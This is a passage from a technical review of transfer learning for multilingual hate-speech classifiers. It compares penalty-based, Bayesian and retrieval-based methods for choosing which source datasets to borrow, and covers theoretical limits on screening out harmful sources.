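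The method reached an AUC of 0.96, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen polluted day higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An "oracle" that pooled Beijing with Zhangjiakou and Shenzhen from the start reached 0.99. But the researchers picked those two cities by looking at what the truncated penalty had kept over the whole month, so this comparison can't show whether the penalty chose the right cities. With only 28 days to rank, the difference between the two scores may also be due to chance.

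### Limiting how far the target can move

Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, use a penalty without a maximum and get their protection in another way. In the truncated method, sources pull directly on the target's parameters. Duan and Wang add a shared centre $\theta$ and charge every dataset, including the target, for its distance from it. For a single rate per dataset, the objective is

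$$\sum_{j}n_j\left[\tfrac12(\theta_j-r_j)^2+\lambda_j|\theta_j-\theta|\right],\qquad \lambda_j=\frac{c}{\sqrt{n_j}},$$

with one constant $c$ for all the datasets. A dataset's final estimate is its own observed rate, moved towards the centre by at most $\lambda_j$. If the centre is closer than that, the estimate equals the centre.

In the example with sources A and B and $c=1$, B still dominates, and the centre ends up at 0.89. But the target has 100 posts, so its estimate can move by at most 0.1, from 0.30 to 0.40, whereas blind pooling moved it to 0.81. The objective is also convex, so the starting point doesn't affect the answer.

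Duan and Wang prove that this works without knowing how similar the datasets are. Suppose there are $m$ datasets with $n$ examples each and a noise variance of 1. All but a share $\varepsilon$ of the true rates lie within $\delta$ of some common value, and the rest can be anywhere. Apart from constants and logarithms, the average squared error is then at most

$$\frac{1}{mn}+\min\left(\delta^2,\frac1n\right)+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

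With 15 datasets of 100 examples each, $\delta=0.05$ and three outliers, the bound is about 0.005, half the error of fitting each dataset separately. If the datasets have nothing in common, the bound is of order $1/n$, the same as for separate fits. This also holds for an outlier, so a language that differs from all the others gains nothing from the pool but should not lose much.

However, this limit can be too loose to help, because the theorem's $\lambda$ is large. For three datasets of 100 examples, it is at least 1.49, and a harmful rate can't move by more than 1 because it always lies between 0 and 1. For real protection, a team has to choose a smaller $c$, for example by testing on held-out target data, but the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

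The two penalties differ most on moderately relevant sources. In the table below, the target has 100 posts with a rate of 0.30, and the only source has 900 posts. The truncated penalty has $\lambda=0.05$ and starts from separate fits, and Duan and Wang's penalty has $c=1$.

| Source rate | Blind pooling | Truncated, τ = 0.1 | Truncated, τ = 0.25 | Duan and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
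| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

All the methods merge the close source with the target. Depending on $\tau$, the truncated penalty either drops the source at 0.50 or merges it completely with the target. Duan and Wang's penalty moves the target part of the way toward that source, but it moves the target just as far for the source at 0.90, which the truncated penalty drops at both settings. A team that expects a few highly irrelevant sources would do better with truncation, provided the algorithm finds the right solution, while a team that expects many sources of doubtful relevance has more reason to limit how far the target can move.

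Duan and Wang's guarantee is also hard to extend from a single rate to a classifier with many words, because their bound for regression assumes that every combination of features varies substantially in every dataset. Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, shows how quickly the guarantee weakens when this assumption fails. Their bound contains the factor $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ measures the variation in the least variable combination. For 100 features drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1, $\rho$ is about 0.01 and the factor is about 10,000. In text, rare words would also make $\rho$ small.

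Kim replaces the distance between parameters with the typical difference between the predictions they give on the dataset's own examples:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}\big(x_i^{\top}(\theta_j-\theta)\big)^2}.$$

The penalty is now zero for a disagreement about a word that never occurs in a dataset, and large for one about a common word. With this penalty, the prediction error for each dataset stays within constant and logarithmic factors of the error from separate fitting, even if the datasets are unrelated or some features hardly vary. Improving on separate fitting also requires the datasets to contain reasonably similar features. Under this guarantee, severe covariate shift can remove the benefit of borrowing, but it should not make predictions much worse than separate fitting would.

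### Penalising each source's weight

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²-HGP*, give each source a weight and penalise the weights. Their method uses Gaussian processes, models that estimate a smooth curve along with the uncertainty at each point. It represents the target's curve as

$$f_T(x)=\sum_j\rho_j f_j(x)+\delta(x),$$

where $f_j$ is the curve of source $j$, $\rho_j$ is its weight and $\delta$ is whatever the sources can't explain. (The full method also translates between datasets that record different features.) A penalty of $\gamma\sum_j|\rho_j|$ pushes the weights towards zero, and a source with a weight of exactly zero has no influence on the target. A source of middling relevance can keep a small weight.

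Here, a source is relevant if its curve, multiplied by a weight, helps reproduce the target's. If a source's curve has the same shape as the target's but is twice as high, the two differ by every parameter distance, but a weight of 0.5 makes them match perfectly. In one simulation, the target was the sum of two thirds of one source's curve and half of another's, and a third source had an unrelated shape. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the weights were 0.69, 0.48 and 0.00075, so the penalty nearly eliminated the third source and left the other two weights close to their true values.

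Over 30 repetitions of this simulation, with 15 target examples each, the typical prediction error was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for a model trained on the target alone. A competing method that combined all three sources without such a penalty had an error of 0.85, a clear case of negative transfer. But Wang, Wang and colleagues also specified which target feature corresponded to which feature in the two useful sources, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The simulation also included no moderately relevant sources. The team would also have to choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, which is unreliable with so few target examples.

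### Averaging over the possible choices

The methods described so far give a single answer about each source. *Bayesian Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Adaptive Shrinkage* (Jamshidian and Telesca, 2025) introduces BLAST, which estimates the probability that each source is informative and averages over the possibilities. Each source has an indicator that is 1 if the source is in the informative group and 0 otherwise. The algorithm draws thousands of plausible combinations of indicators and parameters. At each step, it proposes moving a source to the other group and is more likely to accept the move if it improves the fit to the data. A source's inclusion probability is the share of draws in which it is in the informative group.

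A source of middling relevance therefore gets partial influence. If the target's rate would be 0.40 with the source and 0.30 without it, an inclusion probability of 0.5 gives an average of 0.35. Unlike a truncated penalty, this averaging would also let a team see that the result depends on a doubtful source, because uncertainty about the source widens the interval around the estimate.

The probabilities separated informative from uninformative sources only moderately in simulations with ten sources, 200 parameters and 150 examples per dataset. From a prior of 0.5, they typically rose to about 0.7 for informative sources and fell to about 0.45 or lower for uninformative ones. BLAST therefore used some uninformative sources in almost half of its draws, even though the researchers had made those sources more distinct than usual for this test. Its estimates were still about as accurate as those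 of a version given the set of informative sources in advance.

Jamshidian and Telesca also used BLAST to predict the number of mutations in tumours from the activity of 303 genes. Three cancers served as targets, each with 15 other cancers as sources. BLAST's prediction error was up to 17% lower than that of a lasso trained only on the target. Choosing sources clearly helped for two of the three targets, while all the transfer methods did about equally well for the third. Pooling every source generally did worse than selecting sources, but it still seems to have beaten the lasso, so there was little negative transfer to prevent.

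Many of the inclusion probabilities in the cancer data were close to 0 or 1, but a probability near 1 need not mean that a cancer closely resembles the target. The model assumes that all the informative sources share one set of parameters and all the others share another, so it favors whichever group fits a moderately relevant source better. As the sources grow, the evidence for that group accumulates, and the probability approaches 0 or 1 even if neither group fits well. BLAST is therefore likely to hedge less on very large sources, which can do a small target the most damage.

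## Selecting sources for real hate-speech data

The screening methods in the last two sections have mostly been tested on simulated data, election counties and tumours. The most thorough test of selection on hate speech uses a simpler rule, borrowing the individual posts that most resemble the target's own. In *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) found that this helps a lot when the target has a few dozen labels, but that the average gain is only a point or two once it has 200 or more.

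### Borrowing the nearest posts

Their pool holds 265,671 posts from fourteen datasets. About 37% of the posts are hateful, two thirds are in English and 17% are in Turkish. The eight datasets in other languages (German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Turkish) took turns as the target. For each one, the researchers removed the target language from the pool, drew between 10 and 2,000 labelled target posts, and then did the following:

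1. They converted every post into a list of 1,024 numbers with BGE-M3, a multilingual model that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.
2. For each target post, they found the pool posts at the smallest Euclidean distance. They merged the results and removed exact duplicates, borrowing 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 posts in all.
3. They fine-tuned XLM-T on the target posts and the borrowed posts together.

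The first baseline was XLM-T trained on the target posts alone. The second used Röttger and colleagues' method of training on 20,000 English posts and then on the target posts. Its reported score is always the one from the best of three English datasets. Every score is an average of five runs, and the table gives macro-F1 averaged over the eight languages.

| Target labels | Target only | With 200 nearest | With 2,000 nearest | With 20,000 nearest | 20,000 English posts first |
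|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.8 | 60.4 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 62.1 |
| 200 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| 2,000 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 71.2 |

Averaged over all twelve label counts, borrowing the 2,000 nearest posts scored 66.6 and the English recipe scored 66.5. Retrieval therefore did as well with a tenth as much borrowed data, and the team did not have to choose an English dataset. The English recipe was still better in Spanish and Turkish.

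Some of the large gains at the top of the table are over target-only classifiers that had learned nothing useful. The Hindi one scored exactly 46.87 with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 labels, which is what a classifier that flags no posts would score if about 12% of them were hateful. The French one was stuck in much the same way.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms target-only training, but in 7 of the 96 combinations of language and label count, none of the four amounts of borrowed data beat it. These were Spanish with 200, 400 and 2,000 labels, Turkish with 400, 1,000 and 2,000, and Portuguese with 2,000. The best amount fell short by about half a point at most, so borrowing failed to help in these cases more than it hurt. But a team has to choose the amount before it sees the test scores. If it had always borrowed 2,000 posts, it would have scored below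 target-only training in 16 of the 48 combinations with at least 200 labels.

Average scores fell when the researchers borrowed more than about 2,000 posts, and they conclude that borrowing more data does not always help. I would expect irrelevant posts to cause a gradual decline, but several of the drops are sudden.

Unstable training may explain much of the decline in scores with more borrowed posts. With 2,000 Turkish labels, the score was 87 or 88 with up to 2,000 borrowed posts and 77.5 with 20,000. A failed run that flagged nothing would score about 36, and averaging it with four runs at 88 gives 77.7. Several low Italian scores could also be averages that include failed runs. In Portuguese, Hindi and French, where the scores show no sudden drops, 20,000 borrowed posts did slightly better than 2,000.

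One German result also seems too large to be explained by the borrowed posts. Adding 20 of them to 2,000 German posts raised the score from 73.8 to 79.2, so the two sets of runs may have differed in something besides the data.

### Did nearness matter?

The study does not show whether selection beat the full pool, because it included no model trained on the full pool. The largest runs used 100,000 borrowed posts, in four of the languages. The study also did not test training on 2,000 posts drawn at random, a control also missing from the cluster training in the fourteen-language study.

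A random draw might have done nearly as well. About 40% of the retrieved posts were hateful, close to the pool's 37%, and their mix of languages was roughly the same as the pool's. Changing the embedding model made little difference in a smaller test on Spanish and Arabic. Restricting retrieval to English posts also made little difference. With 2,000 posts, the average score was 66.1 for English-only retrieval and 66.6 for the whole multilingual pool.

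Retrieval also doesn't take labels into account. Ghorbanpour and colleagues print ten target posts with their retrieved neighbours, and in six of the pairs the two posts have opposite labels, including all five Spanish pairs. In one, a Spanish tweet that tells someone to shut up and uses a slur is labelled as hate, while its English neighbour says nearly the same thing and is labelled as harmless. The researchers still call the pair a strong match. Ten hand-picked pairs are weak evidence about 265,671 posts, but they show how a search for similar text can bring in the very posts that two sets of labelling rules would label differently. This happened even though the researchers chose datasets with similar written definitions of hate.

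### Choosing a source by its grammar

Earlier work tried to choose whole languages as sources. In *Transfer Language Selection for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Abusive Language Detection*, Eronen, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2022) trained a separate classifier on each of English, German, Danish, Polish, Russian, Japanese and Korean, and tested it on the other languages without training on labels from the target language. They also examined whether similar languages made better sources.

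With XLM-R, the stronger of the two models, the correlation between language similarity and scores was much weaker when each classifier's score on its own language was excluded. Similarity is perfect in those pairs and scores are naturally high. When they were included, three measures of similarity had correlations of 0.67 to 0.72 with the scores. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.44 for a measure based on consonants in basic words, 0.36 for one based on 42 grammatical features, and 0.01 for shared vocabulary. The later figure of 0.46 in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, from twice as many languages, is close to the highest of these.

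A team cares less about the correlation than about the source it ends up with. The published scores allow a rough calculation:

| How the team picks one source | Average macro-F1 over seven targets |
|---|---|
| At random | 55 |
| Closest grammar | 63 |
| Best source, known afterwards | 70 |

Choosing the source language with the closest grammar identified the best source for Danish, English, Polish and Russian. For German, Japanese and Korean, the source chosen this way scored 15 to 20 points below the best one, which was Russian in all three cases. Across the six targets other than Russian, always using the Russian data would have given an average score of 65, compared with 60 for choosing by grammar.

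Eronen and colleagues suggest that Russian shares word-building and politeness features with Japanese and Korean, but they allow that the datasets could be responsible, which seems at least as likely. The seven datasets label different things (cyberbullying, offence, toxicity or hate), and only 7% of the English posts are harmful, compared with a third of the Russian ones. English was among the worst sources, perhaps because a classifier trained on so few harmful posts flags too few posts. Because each language has only one dataset, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the dataset.

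### Better sources or more data?

Datasets also differ in size, which can make a poor selection rule look good. In the averaging example with 100 target labels, suppose one source has exactly the target's rate but only 200 labels, while another differs by 0.05 and has 900. Pooling with the first gives an expected squared error of 0.0033, and pooling with the second gives 0.0030, so the more distant source looks better. It does better only because it is larger; with 200 labels, its error would be 0.0044.

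Idris, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Budget-Xfer*, set out to remove this confusion by fixing the total number of training sentences. Their targets were Hausa, Yorùbá and Swahili, and their tasks were finding names in text and classifying sentiment, so the study has no harmful content in it. They compared four ways of spending the budget:

- **One source:** everything on the most similar language.
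- **Similar five:** the five most similar languages, with more data from the closer ones.
- **Random five:** five languages drawn at random, in equal shares.
- **Varied five:** five languages similar to the target but not too similar to one another.

Similarity here means how much closer together a model places translations of the same sentence than unrelated sentences. With two models, two budgets per task and three random seeds, there were 288 runs in total. The table shows F1 for the main model, averaged over the three targets.

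| Strategy | Names, 10,000 sentences | Names, 15,000 | Sentiment, 5,000 | Sentiment, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 62.3 | 60.9 | 31.6 | 34.1 |
| Similar five | 66.0 | 66.6 | 50.2 | 47.8 |
| Random five | 68.4 | 68.6 | 42.1 | 44.1 |
| Varied five | 66.5 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 49.4 |

The clearest result is that five sources beat one, but the control failed for this comparison because a single language often had too little data to use up the budget. The one-source runs used only 57% of it on average. For Hausa sentiment, the most similar language was Swahili, which had 1,810 sentences for a budget of 5,000 or 10,000. Where one source could fill the budget, as Hausa could for Swahili sentiment, it beat all three five-source strategies. Idris and colleagues acknowledge that unused budget drives the gap, but still advise teams to always spread their data over several languages.

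The five-source strategies did have equal totals, and among them the choice of sources made no reliable difference. Random sources scored 2 points higher than similar ones at finding names and 4 to 8 points lower on sentiment, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With the second model, the five similar sources did best at finding names.

The noise is large. The one-source runs for Hausa sentiment used the same 1,810 sentences at both budgets but scored 19.9 at one and 26.2 at the other. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), an earlier study of 816 transfer experiments by the same team, found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between this kind of similarity and transfer. Evidently, a correlation of that size does not necessarily lead to a better choice of five languages.

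*Budget-Xfer* trains on no target data and has no target-only baseline, so it cannot detect negative transfer. Sentiment analysis is the closer of its two tasks to hate-speech detection, since both require judging a whole post. This is only a weak reason to prefer similar sources.

### Penalties have not been tried on hate speech

No published study appears to have tested penalty-based source screening on hate speech or toxicity. The closest test on text, by Li, Liu and colleagues, predicted ratings from film reviews and had almost no harmful sources to screen out. Bose and colleagues used a penalty on hate speech, but it acts on words and keeps every source. *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness* (Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina, 2023) reduced negative transfer between sexism, hate-speech and toxicity detection by giving a shared model information about the task, but its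 method doesn't choose among sources either.

The pieces for such a test exist. The truncated penalty needs a model in which each dataset has its own short list of parameters, and a team can get one from a multilingual language model by freezing it, which means never changing its parameters:

1. Run every post, in every language, through the frozen model once and store the resulting features $z$. For Ghorbanpour and colleagues' whole pool, with 1,024 numbers per post, this takes about one gigabyte.
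2. Put the features on a common scale, because a penalty on distances depends on the units.
3. Give each dataset $k$ its own logistic classifier, with parameters $\beta_k$ and a constant $a_k$. The target is dataset 0.
4. Fit all the classifiers together with the truncated-penalty objective from the previous section, using the logistic loss, adding $a_k$ to each post's score and penalising only the $\beta_k$.
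5. Choose $\tau$ and the penalty strengths on held-out target posts, and compare the result with a target-only classifier on the same features.

The penalty excludes the constants $a_k$ so that a source with 50% hateful posts can still merge with a target that has 12%, if both follow the same rule. When one team keeps more of the hateful posts, the constant in the logistic regression changes but $\beta_k$ does not.

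Fitting these classifiers takes far less computation than fine-tuning a language model for every source. Tian and Feng's R package, glmtrans, runs their held-out test with logistic regression. Li, Liu and colleagues' package covers the truncated penalty, but their algorithm for parameter vectors uses squared error, and they work out the case of yes-or-no labels only for matrix-shaped inputs.

### Which assumptions survive the move to text?

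The error bounds assume **sparsity**, meaning that only a few features matter. This is plausible for words but doubtful for the coordinates of a language model's feature vector, because a concept such as contempt for a group may be spread over hundreds of them. With 2,000 target labels and 1,024 features, the target-only term $s\log p/n_0$ is 0.07 if 20 features matter and 3.5 if all of them do, which is too large for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

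The L1 distance also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose two classifiers differ by 1 in a single coordinate. Rotating the feature space can spread that difference evenly over all 1,024 coordinates, at 1/32 each, without changing any prediction. The L1 distance rises from 1 to 32, while the Euclidean distance stays at 1. The same source could therefore fall on either side of $\tau$ depending on the coordinates. Euclidean distance and Kim's distance between predictions would both avoid this problem.

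Another way to avoid the problem is to use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) selected the features that were active much more often on toxic than on harmless English text, then flagged any text that activated one of them. A handful of features was enough for an F1 above 90. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that, for toxicity in several languages, the top 10 to 50 features could do about as well as the full set. The lasso's assumption that only a few features matter therefore looks reasonable for sparse autoencoder features.

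**Features must be comparable across languages** because the penalty compares $\beta_k$ with $\beta_0$ coordinate by coordinate. Word counts don't work because Hindi and Tamil posts share hardly any words. Features from a multilingual model work better, but not equally well for all languages. *Qwen-Scope* looked for toxicity features separately in 13 languages and found the most overlap between European languages and much less between distant ones. Features found in English worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic.

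Classifiers fitted to an Amharic dataset and an English one could have different parameters even if both datasets follow the same labeling rules, because the language model represents an Amharic threat differently from an English one. The penalty would count this difference as model shift and exclude a good source. This risk is greatest for the languages that most need outside data. A team could estimate the size of the effect by translating some source posts into the target language, keeping their labels, and fitting a classifier to each version. Since the labeling rules are the same, any difference in parameters beyond sampling noise would come from the language model or the translation.

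**Clearly separated bad sources** are hard to find in the hate-speech results. The theorem for the truncated penalty requires every harmful source to be more than $2\tau$ from the target. Eronen and colleagues' six sources for Russian scored 45, 48, 57, 65, 71 and 78, with no obvious place to divide good sources from bad. These are transfer scores, not parameter distances, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the condition holds.

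Having few target labels also makes it hard to measure a real difference between the source's and target's parameters. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, each logistic regression parameter estimated from $n_0$ target labels has a sampling variance of at least about $4/n_0$. With 1,024 features and 2,000 target labels, noise alone puts the target's unpenalised estimate about 1.4 from its true parameters in Euclidean distance. For comparison, the full parameter vector has length 2 in a classifier whose logits have a standard deviation of 2. Even a source with exactly the same parameters as the target would therefore look distant. Reducing the features to 50 lowers the noise to about 0.3, provided that those 50 still carry the information needed for classification.

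**Fine-tuning the whole network** invalidates the construction. XLM-T has about 279 million parameters, and the distance between two neural networks' parameters is a poor measure of how much their rules differ. The algorithm also can no longer solve each round's fitting problem exactly. A team could screen its sources on frozen features and then fine-tune on the ones it keeps. But a fine-tuned network can learn to apply different rules to different languages, so it might make good use of a source that the frozen screen rejects. It can also learn a misleading association that is barely detectable in the frozen features. Nobody has checked whether sources rank in the same order under both kinds of training.

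## Proofs that screening cannot always work

Some limits apply to every possible screening method, including any that might avoid the problems of the methods described so far, such as noisy held-out scores or a badly chosen cutoff. When a team estimates a single number, any rule that improves on the target-only baseline for good sources must do worse than that baseline for some other sources. When a pool contains an enormous number of small sources, no rule can reliably find the good ones. The proofs don't rule out useful screening in a pool of ten or fifty languages, but they don't show that it will work.

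### Screening a single number

In the earlier example of estimating how often an ambiguous phrase is harmful, a source at the break-even limit is one standard error from the target, whatever the sizes of the two datasets. If the label noise is Gaussian, a significance test at the 5% level would reject that source only 17% of the time, compared with 5% for a perfect source, so passing the test is weak evidence that a source is good.

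The table shows the expected error with 100 target labels and 900 source labels. Each figure is the expected squared error divided by that of the target-only average, so a figure above 1 means negative transfer. "Test, then pool" drops the source if the test rejects it and otherwise pools everything. The last column uses the best possible weight for the source, which only an oracle that knows $h$ could choose.

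| True difference $h$ | In standard errors | Always pool | Test, then pool | Oracle's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.21 | 2 | 3.70 | 2.29 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 3 | 8.20 | 1.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.53 | 5 | 22.60 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Testing prevents the extreme losses of blind pooling. But when the source and target differ by two standard errors, its error is still more than double that of the target-only average, because the test misses the difference about half the time. A different significance level would change the size of this loss without removing it. With one parameter, the target-only average is admissible, which means that no other rule does at least as well for every possible difference and better for some. Any rule that beats it when the difference is small must therefore do worse for some other difference.

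Rules for deciding how much to pool differ in how much they can lose. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) developed their methods for Google, which wanted to supplement a small, carefully sampled panel of internet users with a larger panel of volunteers. In *Data enriched linear regression*, they compared several rules in simulations with 100 target and 1,000 source observations. Among the rules that let the data decide, testing for a difference and pooling if none was found did worst in the worst case. Choosing a weight by cross-validation was safer, and the safest rule put the estimated difference into the formula for the oracle's weight. The safer rules gained less when the source was close to the target.

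Even for the oracle, a source at distance $h$ is worth at most $1/h^2$ extra target labels when the noise variance is 1, however large the source is. The limit is 400 labels at $h=0.05$ and 25 at $h=0.2$.

### Why several numbers are easier

With three or more parameters, borrowing can beat the target-only baseline at every distance, provided that the team cares about the total error. Let $a$ be a list of $d$ target averages, one per phrase and each based on $n_0$ labels, and let $b$ be the source's averages for the same phrases. Stein shrinkage estimates the target's true rates as

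$$b+\left(1-\frac{d-2}{n_0\|a-b\|^2}\right)(a-b),$$

where $\|a-b\|$ is the Euclidean distance between the lists. If the lists are far apart, the estimate stays close to $a$. If they are close, it moves most of the way to $b$. When $d\ge3$ and the noise is Gaussian with known variance, the expected total squared error is lower than that of $a$ whatever the source's true rates are.

Suppose there are 50 phrases with 100 target labels each, and the source is so large that its averages are practically exact. Using the target labels alone gives a total error of 0.50. If the source differs by 0.1 on every phrase, using its averages alone also gives 0.50. Shrinkage gives 0.26, close to the 0.25 that the best single weight would give if the true differences were known. If the source differs by 0.5 on every phrase, its averages give an error of 12.5 and shrinkage gives 0.48. The total distance between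 source and target can be estimated fairly precisely from 50 noisy differences, but not from one.

The guarantee covers the total error, so the error on a single phrase can still rise. Suppose 49 phrases match exactly and one, which for a moderation team could be *porca puttana*, differs by 0.5. Shrinkage cuts the total error from 0.50 to 0.18 but raises the error on the phrase that differs from 0.01 to about 0.11.

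Chen, Owen and Shi prove a similar result for their own method, which weights two separately fitted regressions and estimates the noise from the data. The result requires Gaussian errors, at least five parameters and at least ten more target examples than parameters. A classifier with 20,000 word parameters and 500 labelled posts has far too few examples, and its yes-or-no labels do not have Gaussian errors. In simulations with ten parameters and a perfect source, target-only training had three to five times the oracle's error, while the error of their best data-driven methods was within about 15 to 25% of the oracle's.

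### A better estimate without a smaller margin of error

Medical statisticians face the one-number problem when they combine a small randomised trial, which is the target, with a large set of patient records that may be biased. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) studies how well any method can do when the bias is unknown. It compares methods with an oracle that pools the data if the bias is below a threshold and otherwise uses the trial alone. It also constructs a rule that doesn't require knowing the bias and whose squared error is within logarithmic factors of the oracle's.

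This is compatible with admissibility, because a logarithmic factor allows the rule to do worse than the target-only average. It also weakens the guarantee when there is little to gain. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so for a target with 100 labels even one such factor could cancel a fourfold improvement.

Chen, Zhang and Ye prove that the same is generally impossible for margins of error. Unless the team has strong prior knowledge that the bias is small, a confidence interval that is valid for every possible bias can be shorter than the target-only interval by at most a constant factor. The one-standard-error problem explains why. With 100 target and 900 source labels, the target-only 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.20, and the pooled interval is plus or minus 0.06. If the true difference between source and target is 0.1, which the data can hardly distinguish from zero,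 the pooled interval contains the true target rate less than one time in five. A team can therefore use borrowed data to improve its estimate of how often a phrase is harmful, but it usually can't justify a much smaller margin of error.

### How useful is a source for a given target?

The most general negative results concern classifiers. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) considered many sources that all have the same best classifier as the target. This rules out outright conflicts between labelling rules, but the sources may still contain different text and some may have noisier labels than others.

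They measure a source's usefulness by its transfer exponent $\rho$. Let $\mathcal E_S(f)$ be the excess error of classifier $f$ on the source, meaning its error minus that of the best classifier, and let $\mathcal E_T(f)$ be the same quantity on the target. The source has transfer exponent $\rho$ if, for some constant $C$ and every classifier $f$ under consideration,

$$\mathcal E_T(f)\le C\,\mathcal E_S(f)^{1/\rho}.$$

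With $\rho=1$, a classifier that is nearly perfect on the source is about as good on the target. With $\rho=2$, an excess error of 1% on the source allows 10% on the target, ignoring the constant. A single source with $n$ examples is about as useful as $n^{1/\rho}$ target examples, so with $\rho=2$, 10,000 source posts are about as useful as 100 target posts. If $\rho$ is infinite, doing well on the source gives no guarantee about the target.

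The exponent is high when the source data contain little information about the posts that matter in the target. A classifier can get every post about snakes wrong and still do well on football fan pages, but not on a farmers' forum. The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer, so data from the farmers' forum could be useful for the fan pages even if the reverse is not true.

### Ten good sources among ten thousand

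Hanneke and Kpotufe prove their theorem with two kinds of source. Benign sources contain only the ambiguous text, and their labels are always correct. Noisy sources rarely contain that text, and their labels for it are only slightly more accurate than coin flips. The learner isn't told which sources are benign.

A simplified version shows why this is hard. Suppose each source has five labels for one ambiguous phrase, ten good sources always label it correctly, and 10,000 noisy sources choose each label by coin flip. Five coin flips all agree one time in sixteen, so about 625 noisy sources will look as consistent as the good ones, and roughly half of those will be unanimous for the wrong label. The good sources add ten to the count of unanimous sources for the correct label, but chance typically shifts the difference between the two counts by about 25. The best strategy here is to pick the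 label with more unanimous sources, and it is correct only about 66% of the time. A learner that knows which sources are good needs just one of their labels.

The theorem makes this general. Without knowing how the sources rank, no learner can guarantee an error that shrinks faster, apart from constants, than

$$n_0^{-1/(2-\beta)},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of target labels. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, describes label noise. At $\beta=0$, some labels may be arbitrarily close to coin flips and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_0}$. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the rate approaches $1/n_0$. A learner trained on the target alone already achieves this rate, up to constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore rules out a guaranteed improvement in the rate, but it does not force anyone into negative transfer, because a team can always ignore the sources.

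A learner that knows how the sources rank by transfer exponent can do far better, and adding good sources can make its error as small as desired. It starts with the best source, then takes the best two, and so on. For each set, it keeps every classifier whose error is too close to the lowest to rule out, and it returns one that it kept in every round. Good sources rule out the wrong classifiers early, and later sets full of noise very probably won't rule out the right one. The learner doesn't need to know the exponents or where the good sources end. Mistakes in the ranking matter little unless they place a bad source above a good one.

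Trans-Lasso also builds its candidates from a ranking, but it has to estimate that ranking from the same scarce labels. The theorem's ranking comes from outside the data. A moderation team could get one from speakers who know which communities use similar insults, or from annotators who have compared the labelling policies.

The constants in the proof are too extreme for the theorem to give useful predictions about a particular pool. The proof establishes a probability of failure of only about one in 100,000. At $\beta=0$, its conditions require more than 16 million noisy sources with one label per source, and about $10^{45}$ with ten labels per source. The simplified example shows that confusion can begin with far fewer sources.

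### When pooling is good enough

Sharing a best classifier does not make pooling safe. Suppose 100 target posts contain an ambiguous phrase and annotators label it correctly 75% of the time. The target labels alone almost never point the wrong way. Adding 80,000 labels that are practically coin flips gives the pooled classifier the wrong answer about 43% of the time, because chance in the source outweighs the target's lead. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a general version of this. (Their published statement puts the expected excess error at 1/4 or more, but the proof shows only that an error of this size occurs with some fixed probability.)

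Pooling is nearly optimal when $\beta=1$, which includes cases where annotators favour the best classifier's label by at least a fixed margin for every kind of text. Hate-speech data probably lacks such a margin. Toraman and colleagues' annotators often disagreed, which suggests that many posts are close calls.

Pooling also works when a constant fraction of the data comes from good sources. If a tenth of the pooled examples are good, the excess error on them is at most ten times the average over the whole pool, and that average keeps falling as the pool grows. The error then falls at the same rate as if the team had used only the good sources, but the rate ignores a constant factor that can be large enough to matter to a moderation team. With 50 sources of equal size, five of them good, and the noisiest labels, the guarantee for pooling is about three times worse than for the five good sources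 alone.

With only one source, some procedure always comes close to the best possible rate without outside information.

### Larger datasets do not remove the obstacle

The 2020 proof applies only when each source has fewer than $2/\beta-1$ examples, which is at most two at $\beta=0.5$. In the example with 10,000 coin-flipping sources, the ten good sources would stand out if every source had 20 labels instead of five, because a coin-flipping source would almost never be unanimous. It therefore seemed possible that larger datasets would let a learner rank the sources itself.

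In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) prove that this is not true in general. They replace the perfectly labelled sources with "fair" ones, whose labels are also noisy, but less noisy than those of the other sources. The fair sources have the same distribution as the target, for which the learner has no separate data. For any dataset size $n$ and any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, with enough sources, no learner can match what an informed one can guarantee, as before. All the sources still share one best classifier, so allowing them to disagree would only make the problem harder.

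The number of sources $N$ must satisfy

$$N\ge n^{\,n\beta/(1-\beta)}.$$

At $\beta=0.5$, this is 3,125 sources for five examples each, ten billion for ten examples, and $10^{200}$ for a hundred. The required number is smaller when $\beta$ is close to 0, but then the theorem also says less. Comparing the published formulas, and leaving out constants, shows that the gap between the two error rates is at most $N^{1/8}$. For 50 sources this is a factor of 1.6, and a tenfold gap needs at least 100 million sources. (On the particular sources in the proof, an informed learner does better than its guarantee, so the actual gap there is larger.)

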